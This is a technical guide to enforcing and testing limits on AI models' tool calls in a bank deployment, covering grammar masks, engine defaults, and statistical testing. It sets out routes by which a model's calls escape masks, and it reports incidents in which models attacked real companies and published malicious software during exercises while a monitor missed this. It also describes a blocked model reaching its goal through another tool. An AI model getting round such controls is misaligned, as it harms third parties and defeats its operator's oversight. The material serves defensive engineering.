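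Special tokens, called markers here, separate the parts of a message. Each is a single entry in the model's vocabulary with its own number.

| Marker | Token number | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| START | 200006 | Opens a message header |
| CHANNEL | 200005 | Comes before the channel's name |
| MESSAGE | 200008 | Ends the header and begins the content |
| END | 200007 | Closes a message |
| CALL | 200012 | Closes a tool call and stops generation |
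| RETURN | 200002 | Closes the answer and stops generation |

OpenAI also trained the model on specific descriptions of the two built-in tools. The Python description includes an instruction to run code in the chain of thought and the sentence "The code will not be shown to the user." Here, "the user" means the bank's customer or employee. As the operator running the model, the bank receives every token of the code and can log it. The description also gives a time limit of 120 seconds and lists internet access as unknown, so the actual limits depend on the sandbox the operator supplies.

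The bank can also read the reasoning, which it couldn't do with a hosted model. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises operators not to show the reasoning to end users, because it may contain harmful content or repeat the operator's instructions. The guide also tells operators to drop `analysis` messages from the model's input once it has given its final answer. The bank should save these messages to its log first, since they may contain the reason for a search.

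### Why a grammar that starts after the reasoning misses these calls

Engineers usually want a model to reason in free text and then answer in strict JSON. If the mask that enforces JSON applied from the first token, the model would have to open a brace before doing any reasoning. Inference engines therefore let them delay the mask until the reasoning ends.

SGLang is an open-source inference engine like vLLM. Its guide *Structured Outputs For Reasoning Models* describes the `--reasoning-parser` flag, which identifies where the reasoning ends and disables the grammar until then. The guide lists only DeepSeek R1 and QwQ as supported model families, so an operator running gpt-oss on SGLang should test what the flag does.

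vLLM works in much the same way. When the operator has configured a reasoning parser, vLLM leaves every token unmasked until that parser reports that the reasoning has ended.

This causes little trouble for models that reason in one block and then make their calls. According to vLLM's *Reasoning Outputs*, vLLM looks for function calls only in the content after the reasoning. If the model writes something that looks like a call in its reasoning, vLLM treats it as text, and no tool runs.

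gpt-oss models can make real tool calls in their reasoning. vLLM's parser for these models treats the reasoning as over only when the model opens a message in the `final` channel, and the grammar doesn't apply until then. The grammar therefore doesn't constrain browser and Python calls in `analysis` or calls to the operator's functions in `commentary`. The CALL marker also stops generation, so a response that ends with a search never reaches the `final` channel, and the grammar has no effect on it.

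vLLM has a setting that changes this, `enable_in_reasoning`, which is off by default. When the operator turns it on, vLLM applies the mask from the first token.

| Part of a gpt-oss response | Reasoning parser on, default setting | `enable_in_reasoning` on |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning text | Free | Must fit the grammar |
| Browser or Python call in `analysis` | Free | Must fit the grammar |
| Operator's function in `commentary` | Free | Must fit the grammar |
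| Answer in `final` | Must fit the grammar | Must fit the grammar |

The setting applies to the whole server, so once it is on, every grammar sent to that server has to leave room for reasoning. If a colleague sends an ordinary JSON schema, the model will start writing the JSON at once, without reasoning. According to the same code, vLLM also masks from the first token if the operator configures no reasoning parser.

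### Structural tags

To mask the calls and still let the model think, the bank needs a grammar for the whole response. XGrammar, an open-source library that vLLM and SGLang can use to compute masks, represents such a grammar as a structural tag, which its *Structural Tag Usage* describes as a tree of smaller formats. One format matches a fixed string, another matches JSON that fits a schema, and another accepts any text. A `tag` puts opening and closing markers around one of these, and other formats join them in sequence or allow a choice between them.

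XGrammar's *Tool Calling and Reasoning* documents a function that builds the tree from a model's name and a list of tools, so operators don't always have to write it by hand. The function offers four limits, some of which also appear in the hosted providers' tool-choice settings.

The operator can write the schema for the built-in `browser.search` tool, which none of the hosted providers allow for their search tools. If the operator supplies no schema, any valid JSON will pass.

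**A list of allowed tools.** The grammar contains paths only for the tools on the list, even if the prompt describes others.

Setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits the model to at most one call per response. The model can write text before the call, but the response has to end after it. The bank still has to count the total number of calls across responses itself.

**No calls.** With `tool_choice` set to `"none"`, the model can only reason and answer.

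In XGrammar's code, the ready-made tag for gpt-oss allows built-in tool calls in `commentary` but not in `analysis`, where OpenAI trained the model to make them. The model can therefore use the browser tool to search only by switching to `commentary`. This is safer than being too permissive, but it moves the model away from the format it was trained on.

An earlier version of vLLM's code includes another ready-made tag with the opposite weakness. It names each enabled built-in tool in both channels but accepts any text as the arguments. It also doesn't constrain text until the CHANNEL marker and a channel name appear. OpenAI allows the recipient before that marker, so the model could write "to=python" as free text and then open an ordinary `analysis` message. The tag would accept this header even if the operator had enabled no tools. If the operator supplies its own structural tag, vLLM uses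 it unchanged.

### A grammar with a path to search and none to Python

Suppose the bank runs gpt-oss for its ownership investigation. The model's search tool has two sources, a copy of public company records called `web` and the bank's case files. During its reasoning, the model should be able to search the public records but not the case files. It should have no way to call Python.

The bank can write the grammar as four rules. The names in capitals are the markers from the table above, braces mean "zero or more times", and a vertical bar means "or".

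```
response  = { reasoning START "assistant" } ( search | answer )
reasoning = CHANNEL "analysis" MESSAGE text END
search    = CHANNEL "analysis to=browser.search code" MESSAGE args CALL
answer    = CHANNEL "final" MESSAGE text RETURN
```

The model can write as many reasoning messages as it likes, and must then either search or answer. `text` means any tokens except the markers, which keeps the model from opening a new header in the middle of its reasoning. `args` is JSON that fits the bank's schema. In XGrammar's format, the `search` rule looks like this:

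```json
{
  "type": "tag",
  "begin": {"type": "token", "token": 200005},
  "content": {
    "type": "sequence",
    "elements": [
      {
        "type": "const_string",
        "value": "analysis to=browser.search code"
      },
      {"type": "token", "token": 200008},
      {
        "type": "json_schema",
        "json_schema": {
          "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "query": {"type": "string", "maxLength": 80},
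            "source": {"type": "string", "enum": ["web"]}
          },
          "required": ["query", "source"],
          "additionalProperties": false
        }
      }
    ]
  },
  "end": {"type": "token", "token": 200012}
}
```

The word "code" in the header follows XGrammar's tag for built-in tools. The model can write the same header in more than one way, so the bank should look at a few dozen real calls and add any common variant as an alternative.

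#### An allowed search

Suppose the model finishes a reasoning message, opens the next header with START and the word "assistant", and then searches for the owners of Northgate Foods.

| Step | Token or text generated | What the grammar allows at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | CHANNEL | CHANNEL |
| 2 | "analysis" | "analysis" or "final" |
| 3 | " to" | " to", or MESSAGE to write more reasoning |
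| 4 | "=" | "=" |
| 5 | "browser" | "browser" |
| 6 | ".search" | ".search" |
| 7 | " code" | " code" |
| 8 | MESSAGE | MESSAGE |
| 9 | `{"query": "Northgate Foods shareholders"` | Any string of up to 80 characters as the query |
| 10 | `, "source": "` | The name of the second field |
| 11 | `web` | `web` |
| 12 | `"}`, then CALL | The end of the object, then CALL |

The real vocabulary may split the words differently. This doesn't affect the result, because for a fixed string, the grammar accepts any tokens that spell it.

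If the model tries to search the case files, the mask stops it at step 11. The only value the schema permits is `web`.

#### A blocked Python call

Now suppose the model wants to run some Python. Steps 1 to 4 go exactly as before, since "analysis to=" is the start of either call. At step 5 the probabilities might be:

| Token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| "python" | 0.90 | 0 |
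| "browser" | 0.06 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0.04 | 0 |

The grammar doesn't allow "python" after the equals sign, so the model has to continue with "browser", a search that had only a 6% probability before masking. Masking can distort a model's behavior in this way.

The model could try to reach Python by other routes:

| Route | Result |
|---|---|
| Name Python before the channel | Blocked at step 1, where only CHANNEL is valid |
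| Use `commentary` | Blocked at step 2 |
| Start a Python call inside the reasoning text | Blocked, because `text` excludes the markers |
| Write a program as ordinary reasoning text | Allowed, but no software runs it |

#### Reading pages and limiting the reasoning

As written, the grammar lets the model search but not open results. To let it read pages, the bank needs to add a rule for `browser.open`. A schema works unusually well here because the tool's `id` field, in OpenAI's format, takes either the number of a link on a page the model has already retrieved or a string containing a full web address. If the bank's schema requires an integer, the model can follow links but can't enter an address it has made up. This protects the bank in much the same way as Anthropic's rule against fetching invented addresses.

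The query is still free text, so the bank's code has to check it for the customer's name. A regular expression that excluded the name would need lookahead, which XGrammar's regular expressions don't support, according to vLLM's code.

The grammar can also limit the reasoning text. XGrammar's free-text format accepts a list of forbidden strings and a maximum number of tokens. If the bank forbade "Daniel Marsh", the model could write "the customer" instead and continue the same reasoning. A token limit is harder to get around, because at the limit the only valid continuation is the closing marker. But in this grammar the limit would apply to each reasoning message separately, and the model can always start another.

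#### Is this better than leaving Python out?

The simplest way to prevent Python from running is not to connect a Python interpreter. The bank runs the tools as well as the model, so a call to a missing tool does nothing, even if the grammar allows the call. The bank should leave out the interpreter whether or not the grammar blocks Python, and remove Python's description from the prompt so that the model is less likely to try to use it.

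The grammar matters more if the engine runs the tools, because calls can then run without passing through the bank's checking code, much as they would with a hosted tool. This can happen in vLLM when a tool server and an agent loop connect gpt-oss to browser and Python tools and let the model decide when to use them. According to vLLM's *GPT OSS*, no tool runs on the chat completions endpoint, so the bank could use that endpoint and run each call itself.

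A grammar also prevents some failed calls, which take time and can confuse the model. Because the schema stays on the bank's machines, it can list account numbers or company names that the bank would rather not put in a provider's schema cache. But if the bank has time to implement only a grammar or a code check, it should implement the code check.

### A marker can be one token or several

The grammar in the worked example identifies markers by number, but many ready-made grammars identify them by their text. This difference can determine whether software runs a call.

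When a model's tool calls open with a special token, the model can usually spell out the same marker with ordinary tokens (an angle bracket, the name and another bracket). The two versions look identical in a log. XGrammar treats markers as text by default, so its grammars accept either version, but the parser that finds calls in the finished output may recognise only the special token.

| | Parser recognises only the special token | Parser recognises the text |
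|---|---|---|
| **Grammar matches the special token** | They agree | A spelled-out call can pass as free text, and the software may run it |
| **Grammar matches the text** | A spelled-out call fits the grammar, but the parser misses it | They agree |

The top right combination is the dangerous one because the special token never appears, so the mask never starts, but the parser still picks up a call whose arguments no schema has limited. In the bottom left case, the model only loses a call, which is annoying but safe.

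XGrammar's `token_markers` setting makes the grammar require the special tokens. XGrammar warns developers to use it only with parsers that recognise markers by number, for the reason above. The setting supports several model formats, including those of Qwen3 and GLM-4.7, but not harmony, the format gpt-oss uses. To require the special tokens for gpt-oss, an operator has to write token numbers into the grammar, as the example does.

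OpenAI's parser for gpt-oss and vLLM's check for the end of the reasoning both take token IDs as input, so the bank's grammar is consistent with them. That would change if a developer replaced the parser with a text search for anything that looks like a call.

A grammar also has to include every marker the model needs. If it leaves one out, the whole request may fail, as a user reported for GLM-5.2 in the bug report *tool_choice*.

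### Defaults that decide whether anything is enforced

Everything so far assumes that the software applies the grammar. Often it depends on a setting that the operator may not have chosen.

vLLM's *Tool Calling* guide says that the schema always applies when a request forces the model to call a tool. With automatic tool choice, where the model decides whether to call one, vLLM builds a mask only if at least one tool sets its function's `strict` field to true. An earlier version of the guide says that vLLM didn't constrain automatic calls at all, so setting `strict` on an old release could have no effect on them.

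If the operator leaves `strict` out, the result depends on the software:

| Software | `strict` left out |
|---|---|
| XGrammar's ready-made tags | The schema applies |
| vLLM with automatic tool choice | The arguments are free, and there is no mask at all unless another tool is strict |
| NVIDIA Dynamo | The schema applies, if Dynamo can build a mask |

An operator can avoid the question by setting `"strict": true` on every function. vLLM also has a server-level setting that makes every tool strict, whatever the request contains.

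vLLM also chooses automatically between several mask libraries unless the operator names one, and its developers warn that the choice can change with each release. The bank should name XGrammar explicitly, since it wrote the grammar for that library.

#### NVIDIA Dynamo in November 2026

NVIDIA Dynamo is serving software that sits in front of an inference engine such as vLLM, SGLang or NVIDIA's own TensorRT-LLM. Structural tags are on by default, according to NVIDIA's November 2026 documentation, *Structural Tag (Guided Decoding for Tool Calls)*. Several common set-ups nevertheless have no mask, though an administrator could reasonably conclude from the default that one is working.

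| Situation | What happens | Does the request go through? |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamo's parser for the model can't build a structural tag | The model generates calls without a mask, and the parser does its best with them | Yes |
| TensorRT-LLM with its default settings | The engine ignores the tag and the tool schemas | Yes |
| The model's format can't express part of a schema | Dynamo relaxes that part | Yes |
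| Dynamo can't build a tag for an automatic tool choice | The call may have no mask | Yes |
| The schema uses lookahead | The engine may reject it | No |

Only the last of these is likely to come to anyone's attention.

gpt-oss may well fall into the first row. NVIDIA's list of tested parsers includes ones for Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models but none for gpt-oss. The list covers only the parsers built into Dynamo itself. Dynamo can also use the parser that comes with vLLM or SGLang, which may support more models, so the answer depends on the exact set-up.

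With TensorRT-LLM, an operator has to opt in to guided decoding, NVIDIA's term for masking. But NVIDIA currently tells affected operators who have opted in with XGrammar to turn off Dynamo's structural tags until it fixes a known problem. Until then, a bank that needs the mask would do better to use Dynamo with another engine.

Dynamo also checks any schema marked `strict` before the model runs and rejects invalid ones with an error, even if structural tags are off. A developer who sees a bad schema fail and a good one pass may therefore think that strict mode works, when Dynamo has only checked the schema. NVIDIA notes that passing the check doesn't guarantee that the engine enforces every constraint.

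The `reasoning_boundary` setting determines which software handles the end of the reasoning. Either the structural tag includes the reasoning and its closing marker, or the engine waits for the reasoning to finish and then starts the grammar. By default, Dynamo uses the policy the engine reports. If the operator chooses the engine explicitly, Dynamo assumes the engine is configured to match. For gpt-oss, an engine that waits would bring back the original gap, because the model makes browser and Python calls before the grammar starts.

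When a request bans all tool calls by setting `tool_choice` to `"none"`, Dynamo's own front end can mask the strings that open a tool call. Its Python front ends for vLLM and SGLang don't add this mask and rely instead on the prompt and on how they process the response. Dynamo also normally removes the tool descriptions from the prompt. Operators can keep them there to reuse cached work between requests, but NVIDIA warns that answers may then include awkward phrasing or fragments of tool calls.

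The option `tool_arguments_any_order` weakens the schema. It lets the model write fields in any order, but the grammar then stops tracking which fields have appeared. In XGrammar's example, an object that requires fields `a` and `b` would pass with `a` twice and no `b`. In the bank's search function, the model could write two queries and leave out the source, and the search tool would then use its default source.

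### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4

Newer open models are easier to constrain in one way, because their tool calls tend to come after the reasoning. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, has separate channels for its response and its tools, and vLLM's grammar for the model always puts the response channel first. A grammar that starts when the reasoning ends should therefore still cover the tool calls.

| | gpt-oss | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 |
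|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made tag in XGrammar | Yes, but with built-in tools in `commentary` only | Yes | Yes |
| `token_markers` setting in XGrammar | No | No | No |
| On Dynamo's list of tested parsers | No | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K3's tool-call arguments are harder to limit. The model writes each argument in its own block and gives strings as raw text, not JSON, so an ordinary JSON grammar can't check them. For simpler cases, vLLM's developers use a grammar that strictly enforces a list of permitted strings if the list has at most 256 values. The grammar can also enforce a maximum length of up to 4,096 characters, which the developers added after overlong junk strings got through.

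However, the same grammar doesn't ensure that a call includes every required field. If a function has required fields, the grammar requires only one or more arguments, which can repeat and appear in any order. The bank's search function needs both a query and a source, but a call with only a query would pass.

By default, XGrammar's own tag for Kimi K3 drops length limits on ordinary strings and gives a warning. vLLM's grammar could therefore enforce the bank's 80-character cap while XGrammar's does not, even with the same model and schema. The bank's code should check the length and the required fields again when the call arrives.

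XGrammar has separate styles for DeepSeek V4 and V4.1-Flash, so a bank that upgrades from one to the other also has to change the style name. XGrammar's tag for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 puts tool calls after a single block of reasoning, as most such formats do. On Dynamo, the newer tag builder for V4 works only if the operator sets `DYN_PARSER_VERSION=2` on both the worker that runs the model and the front end that receives requests.

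When an operator turns structural tags off, Dynamo's own front end still applies them to Kimi K3 if the request names the function that the model must call. An administrator who tests only that kind of request would wrongly conclude that the mask is still on for automatic tool choice, which most agents use.

### Renting an open-weight model

Many companies would rather not buy the hardware. They can instead pay a hosting company such as Together AI by the token to run an open-weight model, as they would with a closed model. The weights are still public, but the decoding loop runs on the host's machines, which makes the host the provider.

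OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss through an API that they don't need to deal with the harmony format, because the host's software handles it. But the host then also chooses the parser, the engine's version and the point where the mask starts. The bank can't turn on `enable_in_reasoning` on the host's server. It can send its grammar only if the host's API accepts structural tags, and even then the host might apply the grammar only after the reasoning.

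Before signing a contract, the bank should ask which engine and version the host runs, whether a grammar covers the `analysis` channel, and what happens to a request when the software can't build a mask. It should also ask whether the host runs the browser and Python tools itself. If so, those are hosted tools, and the bank must again rely on the provider's settings.

Renting still has advantages over a closed model. The host can return the full reasoning, because OpenAI publishes a format for doing so. The bank can also move the same model elsewhere if the host's limits turn out to be poor.

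The bank can also lease a server with suitable processors and install vLLM and the model weights itself. It then controls the decoding loop and every setting described here, but it has to maintain the software, and any upgrade may change a default that its grammar relies on.

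## Test whether a limit holds

A blocklist that the provider ignores and a grammar that the engine never applies both look fine in a configuration file. The bank can find out whether a limit works only by trying to break it, and the answer may change when somebody updates the model, the engine or the provider's service. The test has five steps:

1. Write the limit as an event that either happens or doesn't. "The assistant stays on two sites" is too vague to test, but "the assistant fetches a page from a third site" is specific enough.
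2. Turn the limit off and find a task on which the model makes the forbidden call.
3. Turn the limit on and run that task many times, with realistic variations.
4. Look for the event in the provider's record, and also in a trace that the provider doesn't produce, such as the log of a server the bank owns.
5. Save the results with every version number and setting, and repeat the test when any of them changes.

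A clean result means little without step 2, because a working grammar and a broken one give the same result if the model never tries to call Python. A mask also hides the attempts, so the bank has to estimate their number from runs without the mask. If the model calls Python in 10 of 100 such runs, then only about 300 of 3,000 runs with the mask test the limit.

Developers can also test a limit with a prompt designed to make the model break it. In *Guaranteed structured output is not working (bug report)*, a user of Groq, a company that hosts open-weight models, took an example from Groq's documentation and changed only the prompt, to mislead the model into writing JSON that broke the required schema. A capable model usually writes the right format when the prompt asks for it, so passing a test with an ordinary prompt is weak evidence that the mask works.

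Testing a limit on easy inputs can also mislead. In *thinking_token_budget silently ignored when passed via extra_args in vLLM 0.18.0*, a developer who extracts data from document images wanted to cap the length of the model's reasoning. vLLM accepted the setting without an error, and the cap seemed to work on a trivial input, but vLLM didn't enforce it on real pages.

For the bank, the tests could look like this:

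| Limit | What counts as a failure | How to provoke it | Evidence outside the provider's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 8 hosted searches per turn | A ninth search finishes | Ask about 20 companies at once | None, except perhaps the bill |
| Web fetch limited to two sites | The model reads the bank's test page on a third site | Give the page's address and ask for a fact found only there | The test server's log |
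| No network for hosted code | A connection from the container reaches the test server | Ask for a program that opens one | The test server's log |
| No Python calls from a self-hosted model | The parser finds a Python call | Set a calculation that the model normally does in Python | A dummy interpreter that logs calls and runs nothing |
| No customer names in the bank's own search tool | The search service receives the name | Ask how an invented customer is connected to a supplier | The search service's log |

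An empty server log doesn't prove that the model didn't read a web page, because the provider may have used a saved copy. The test page should therefore contain an invented fact, such as a registration number. If the number appears in the answer, the model has read the page, whether or not the server recorded a visit.

The bank also needs a control test that should succeed. Before concluding that no connection left the container, it should open a connection from an ordinary computer and check that the log records it.

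### Check the test environment first

A test that provokes forbidden calls can do real damage if the limit fails. In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the exercise environments, which an outside partner built, connected to the internet.

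Anthropic's earlier account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), says that neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed its records that July. In one exercise, the partner had given a fictional target the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company. In another, the model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran.

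Reviewing the records afterward could not replace checking the connection beforehand. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. A fourth incident, from January 2026, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public internet addresses and found no other case as severe.

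Anthropic concluded that checking all the routes to the internet before the exercises and monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner. The bank can check the routes in an afternoon by trying to reach its own server from inside the sandbox directly, by domain name, through any proxy and through any package mirror. It should also use invented customers and check that none of its fictional companies shares a name with a real one.

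The model's own account of its surroundings can't show whether a limit holds. When Anthropic tested a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, the monitor missed the malicious package because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. A server log avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the model's reasoning.

### A cap of 10 and 18 completed searches

In *Max_tool_calls exceeded*, a 2026 post on OpenAI's community forum, a developer describes a request to GPT-5.6 Sol that set `max_tool_calls` to 10. The request ran in background mode and also turned on compaction, which shortens a long conversation, with a threshold of 100,000 tokens. OpenAI's stored response listed the following items, in order:

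1. Eight completed searches
2. One compaction
3. Ten more completed searches
4. One further search, still marked "searching"

The total was 18 completed searches. Another response in the same chain of requests had stopped correctly, with ten completed searches and an eleventh marked "searching".

The developer's explanation is that the count reset to zero at the compaction. This fits the sequence well, since the cap held after the compaction just as it did in the other response. If the explanation is right, a request with a cap of 10 and three compactions could run up to 40 searches.

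This is one developer's report of one response, and nobody in the thread confirmed the cause or announced a fix. The developer mentions earlier complaints that requests had exceeded the cap, which may have had the same cause. One well-documented case shows that a cap can fail, but not how often.

An operator could test the explanation by running the same long task with two compaction thresholds. If the threshold is too high for the task to reach, the searches should stop at 10. With a much lower threshold, the total should exceed 10 only after a compaction. Tests with short requests will never find this fault.

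Until OpenAI explains the behavior, operators that depend on the cap should count search items as they arrive and cancel the response when the count reaches their own limit. One more search may finish before the cancellation takes effect, which is still better than eight.

### Blocked domains in 13 of 213 tests

Another developer reported a problem with OpenAI's blocklist the same year, in *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*. Each test gave GPT-5.4 mini a company's website, asked for basic information about the company, and required the model to use a tool. The developer asked OpenAI to return the sources of each search and compared them with the blocklist.

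Blocked domains appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 tests (6.1%). The developer had already ruled out some common mistakes, such as using the older preview tool, including paths in the domain entries, or listing more than 100 domains. Later runs gave 5, 13 or 65 cases.

One person suggested that OpenAI might apply the filter inconsistently, fail to match different forms of the same address, or filter pages only after retrieving them. Another could not reproduce the problem. They confirmed that OpenAI's Python library omits the blocklist from its type definitions, but said that the API accepts the setting. The developer later wrote that the problem had not come back in two or three further runs, but nobody announced a fix.

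It is hard to say what failed, because the developer came to doubt what the list of sources contains, and a blocked address in that list doesn't prove that the model read the page. An invented fact on a blocked test page would have shown whether the model could read it.

The post also gives no result for the same tests without a blocklist, so the 6.1% figure doesn't show how well the filter worked. If unfiltered searches would have returned those domains in 200 of the 213 tests, the filter worked most of the time, but if they would have returned them in only 13, it did nothing.

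If every run had 213 tests and the same 6.1% failure rate, chance would usually produce between 6 and 20 failures in each. A run with 65 is far outside that range, so something changed between runs, possibly OpenAI's service, the search results or the developer's own set-up.

The same reasoning applies to the problem's disappearance. If the problem had kept occurring in 6.1% of tests, the chance of 213 clean tests in a row would be (200/213)²¹³, or less than one in 600,000. Luck therefore doesn't explain the later results if those runs were that size. But nobody knows what changed, so an operator can't assume that the problem won't return.

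### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the bank repeats the blocklist test and gets no failures in 213 trials. Let *p* be the true failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce such a result only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

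For 213 trials, this gives 1.4%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

At a failure rate of 1.4%, the chance of at least one failure in 100 requests is about three in four.

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Chance of at least one failure in 100 requests at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
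| 213 | 1.4% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10% |

A developer who tries a limit five times and sees it hold has therefore ruled out very little. To show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs about 3,000 clean trials. If one of them fails, the bank needs about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim. It shouldn't discard the failure and start again unless it has found and fixed the cause.

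These figures hold only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Running one prompt 3,000 times mostly tests that prompt. With the compaction fault, for example, a suite of short requests could pass a million times while every long request exceeded the cap. The bank should therefore vary conversation length, the number of tools, streaming, background mode and whether a program makes the call. Testers should report results for each condition separately, because a good average can hide one condition that always fails.

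The acceptable failure rate also depends on how much harm a failure would do. The bank may accept one search in a thousand on an unapproved news site, but it shouldn't accept the same rate of unauthorised payments, which 3,000 clean trials barely rule out. For payments, the bank should put a check in its own code and use the trials to look for mistakes in that check.

### Tokens that escaped the grammar in vLLM

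Self-hosting lets the bank inspect the code that applies a mask, but that code can have bugs too. One bug in vLLM affected speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small, fast program draft several tokens that the main model then checks as a batch in one step. The engine needs a separate mask for each position in the batch, because each drafted token changes what the grammar allows next.

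In vLLM's code from June 2026, the engine checked once per request at each step whether the grammar applied, before it went through the drafted tokens. If the model was still reasoning at the start of the step, the engine left every position in the batch unmasked, even those after the marker that ends the reasoning, where the grammar should have applied.

Suppose the schema allows only a field called `query`, and the batch has four drafted tokens:

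| Drafted token | Should the grammar apply? | Did vLLM apply it? |
|---|---|---|
| "done" | No, the model is still reasoning | No |
| The end-of-reasoning marker | No | No |
| `{"` | Yes | No |
| `note` | Yes, and it should exclude this token | No |

vLLM applied the mask at the next step. But for an ordinary JSON schema, it also didn't advance the grammar until then, so the grammar started from the beginning, as if the model had not yet written `{"note`. The output could therefore be a stray fragment followed by a complete JSON object.

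Only a few tokens went unmasked each time, but many models name the tool they are calling soon after their reasoning ends, so those tokens could include the tool's name. The fault was also easy to miss, because the output was still valid whenever the model happened to write the right tokens without the mask.

vLLM 0.27.0 appears to fix this fault. Its release notes list a change that advances the grammar "across the reasoning boundary" during speculative decoding. A bank on an older version can turn off speculative decoding, but generation will be slower. The bank's own grammar for gpt-oss should avoid the fault because it needs `enable_in_reasoning`, which keeps the mask on throughout.

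The bank can also check its normal traffic for tokens that escaped the mask. After each response, its code can run the finished tokens through the same grammar again. If the grammar rejects one, the engine must have generated it without the right mask. This check needs no hostile prompts and would catch other bugs of the same kind.

### A required tool call that crashed or hung

In July 2026 a user reported a different failure with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on vLLM 0.24.0. The minimal request in *tool_choice* turned thinking off, asked the model to say hello, supplied one tool with one text field, and required a tool call. The server returned an error. With four tools and no limit on output length, the request hung until the client timed out.

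According to the user, the model outputs special tokens that the grammar doesn't include, one of them probably a thinking-related marker. When such a token arrives, the grammar has no valid next state, so vLLM ends the request. The user suggests that in the hanging case, the engine kept going because it could not find a token that suited both the model and the grammar.

This can't fully explain the crash, because a working mask would have stopped the model from outputting the tokens that the grammar rejected. Either the engine didn't apply the mask at those positions, or the mask and the grammar were out of sync. The logs show vLLM rejecting tokens in groups of four, which would fit speculative decoding, but the report doesn't state whether the user had turned it on.

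The thread contains no reply from the developers and no fix. A crash at least stops a forbidden call, but it also leaves the assistant unusable. The workaround is more dangerous. The user found that automatic tool choice worked, but the tool in the example wasn't marked strict, so vLLM would by default leave automatic calls to it unmasked. Anyone who copies the workaround may get rid of the error by removing the limit. The user also found that naming one function worked, which is safer because vLLM still applies that function's schema.

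A discussion on NVIDIA's developer forum, *The latest community version appears to be buggy*, describes a similar trade-off for Qwen 3.6. One participant traces the errors to new grammars for the model's XML format, which triggered bugs in speculative decoding. The workaround is to set `VLLM_ENFORCE_STRICT_TOOL_CALLING` to false, but the participant says this turns off all guidance of the output, so a required tool choice "essentially" has no effect. After any such workaround, the bank should run the provoking tests again before it puts the assistant back into service.

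### Repeat the test after every update

vLLM changes quickly. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports that the project merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day, and aims to release a new version every two weeks. Version 0.27.0, which apparently fixed the speculative decoding fault, also added strict tool calling for gpt-oss's harmony format. An operator that upgraded for the fix would therefore have received new behavior in the very part of the engine that it relied on.

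vLLM's own tests are extensive, but the bank still needs to run its own. In May 2026 version 0.20.0 passed the project's automated tests and then needed two emergency patches within days. One fault broke gpt-oss on some NVIDIA processors when the operator split the model across several of them. The developers have since added nightly tests of speed, accuracy and function calling. Those tests can show that a model makes the right calls, but that doesn't show it can't make a forbidden one.

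A fault can also come from a library that the engine uses. Luu describes tests that passed on a Monday and crashed that Wednesday because the build had picked up a new version of another package. vLLM's developers now pin the version of every package in their tests and update the packages together. The bank should do the same for the packages on its servers, including the mask library, and retest whenever a version changes.

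Whoever tests the limit should also keep the last version that passed. In *Nvcr.io/nvidia/vllm:26.07-py3*, users found that tool calls failed in NVIDIA's July 2026 package of vLLM. NVIDIA reproduced the fault and found that upgrading XGrammar alone did not reliably fix it. It advised anyone who needed working tool calls to go back to the June package.

With a hosted service, the bank can't keep an old version of the provider's software and may not know when the provider changes it. The best substitute is a small test every night. If a limit starts to fail at the 6.1% rate from the blocklist report, 50 trials that try to provoke a failure have about a 96% chance of catching it on the first night. The chance is only about 40% if the failure rate is 1%, so the bank still needs the longer test before launch.

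Running 3,000 trials on a self-hosted model over a two-week release cycle means running about 215 a day. The bank can't combine trials from different versions, because an update may have changed the failure rate. If it can't finish the test in two weeks, it should stay on a version it has tested and skip some releases, but not security fixes.

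## Judge what the model does when a call is blocked

A limit can pass all of these tests and still leave the bank worse off, because the tests count forbidden calls but don't record what the model does instead.

Suppose an employee asks whether Northgate Foods has any connection to Daniel Marsh, and the bank's code refuses the search that names them both. The model can respond in three ways:

| Outcome | Example | What the employee gets |
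|---|---|---|
| It stops and says so | It reports that it couldn't check for a link | An incomplete but honest answer |
| It gives a worse answer | It reports that there is no link | False reassurance |
| It pursues the same end through something still allowed | It puts the question to another tool that the bank connected for a different job | An answer, and perhaps the leak that the bank wanted to prevent |

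A worse answer is the easiest outcome to miss, because the log shows one refused call and nothing unusual after it. To measure how often each outcome occurs, the bank can rerun past cases with the call blocked and have an employee sort the answers and any later calls into these three groups. It also needs runs without the block, because the model gets some answers wrong anyway. If 12 of 100 answers are wrong with the block and 9 of 100 without it, the difference could easily be chance.

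### How a mask distorts the output

When a mask blocks a call, the outcome depends partly on how the mask rescales the token probabilities. It keeps the allowed tokens in their original proportions, regardless of how likely the model is to reach a valid output from each one.

Suppose an output can start with token A or token B, and the mask allows both because each can lead to something valid.

| First token | Model's probability | Chance of a valid completion without a mask | Product | Share of valid outputs without a mask | Share with a mask |
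|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 | 9% | 90% |
| B | 0.1 | 90% | 0.090 | 91% | 10% |

If the model wrote freely and the bank discarded every invalid output, about 9% of the remaining outputs would start with A. With step-by-step masking, 90% do, because once the model has started with A, the mask forces it into one of the few valid endings, which it would almost never have written otherwise.

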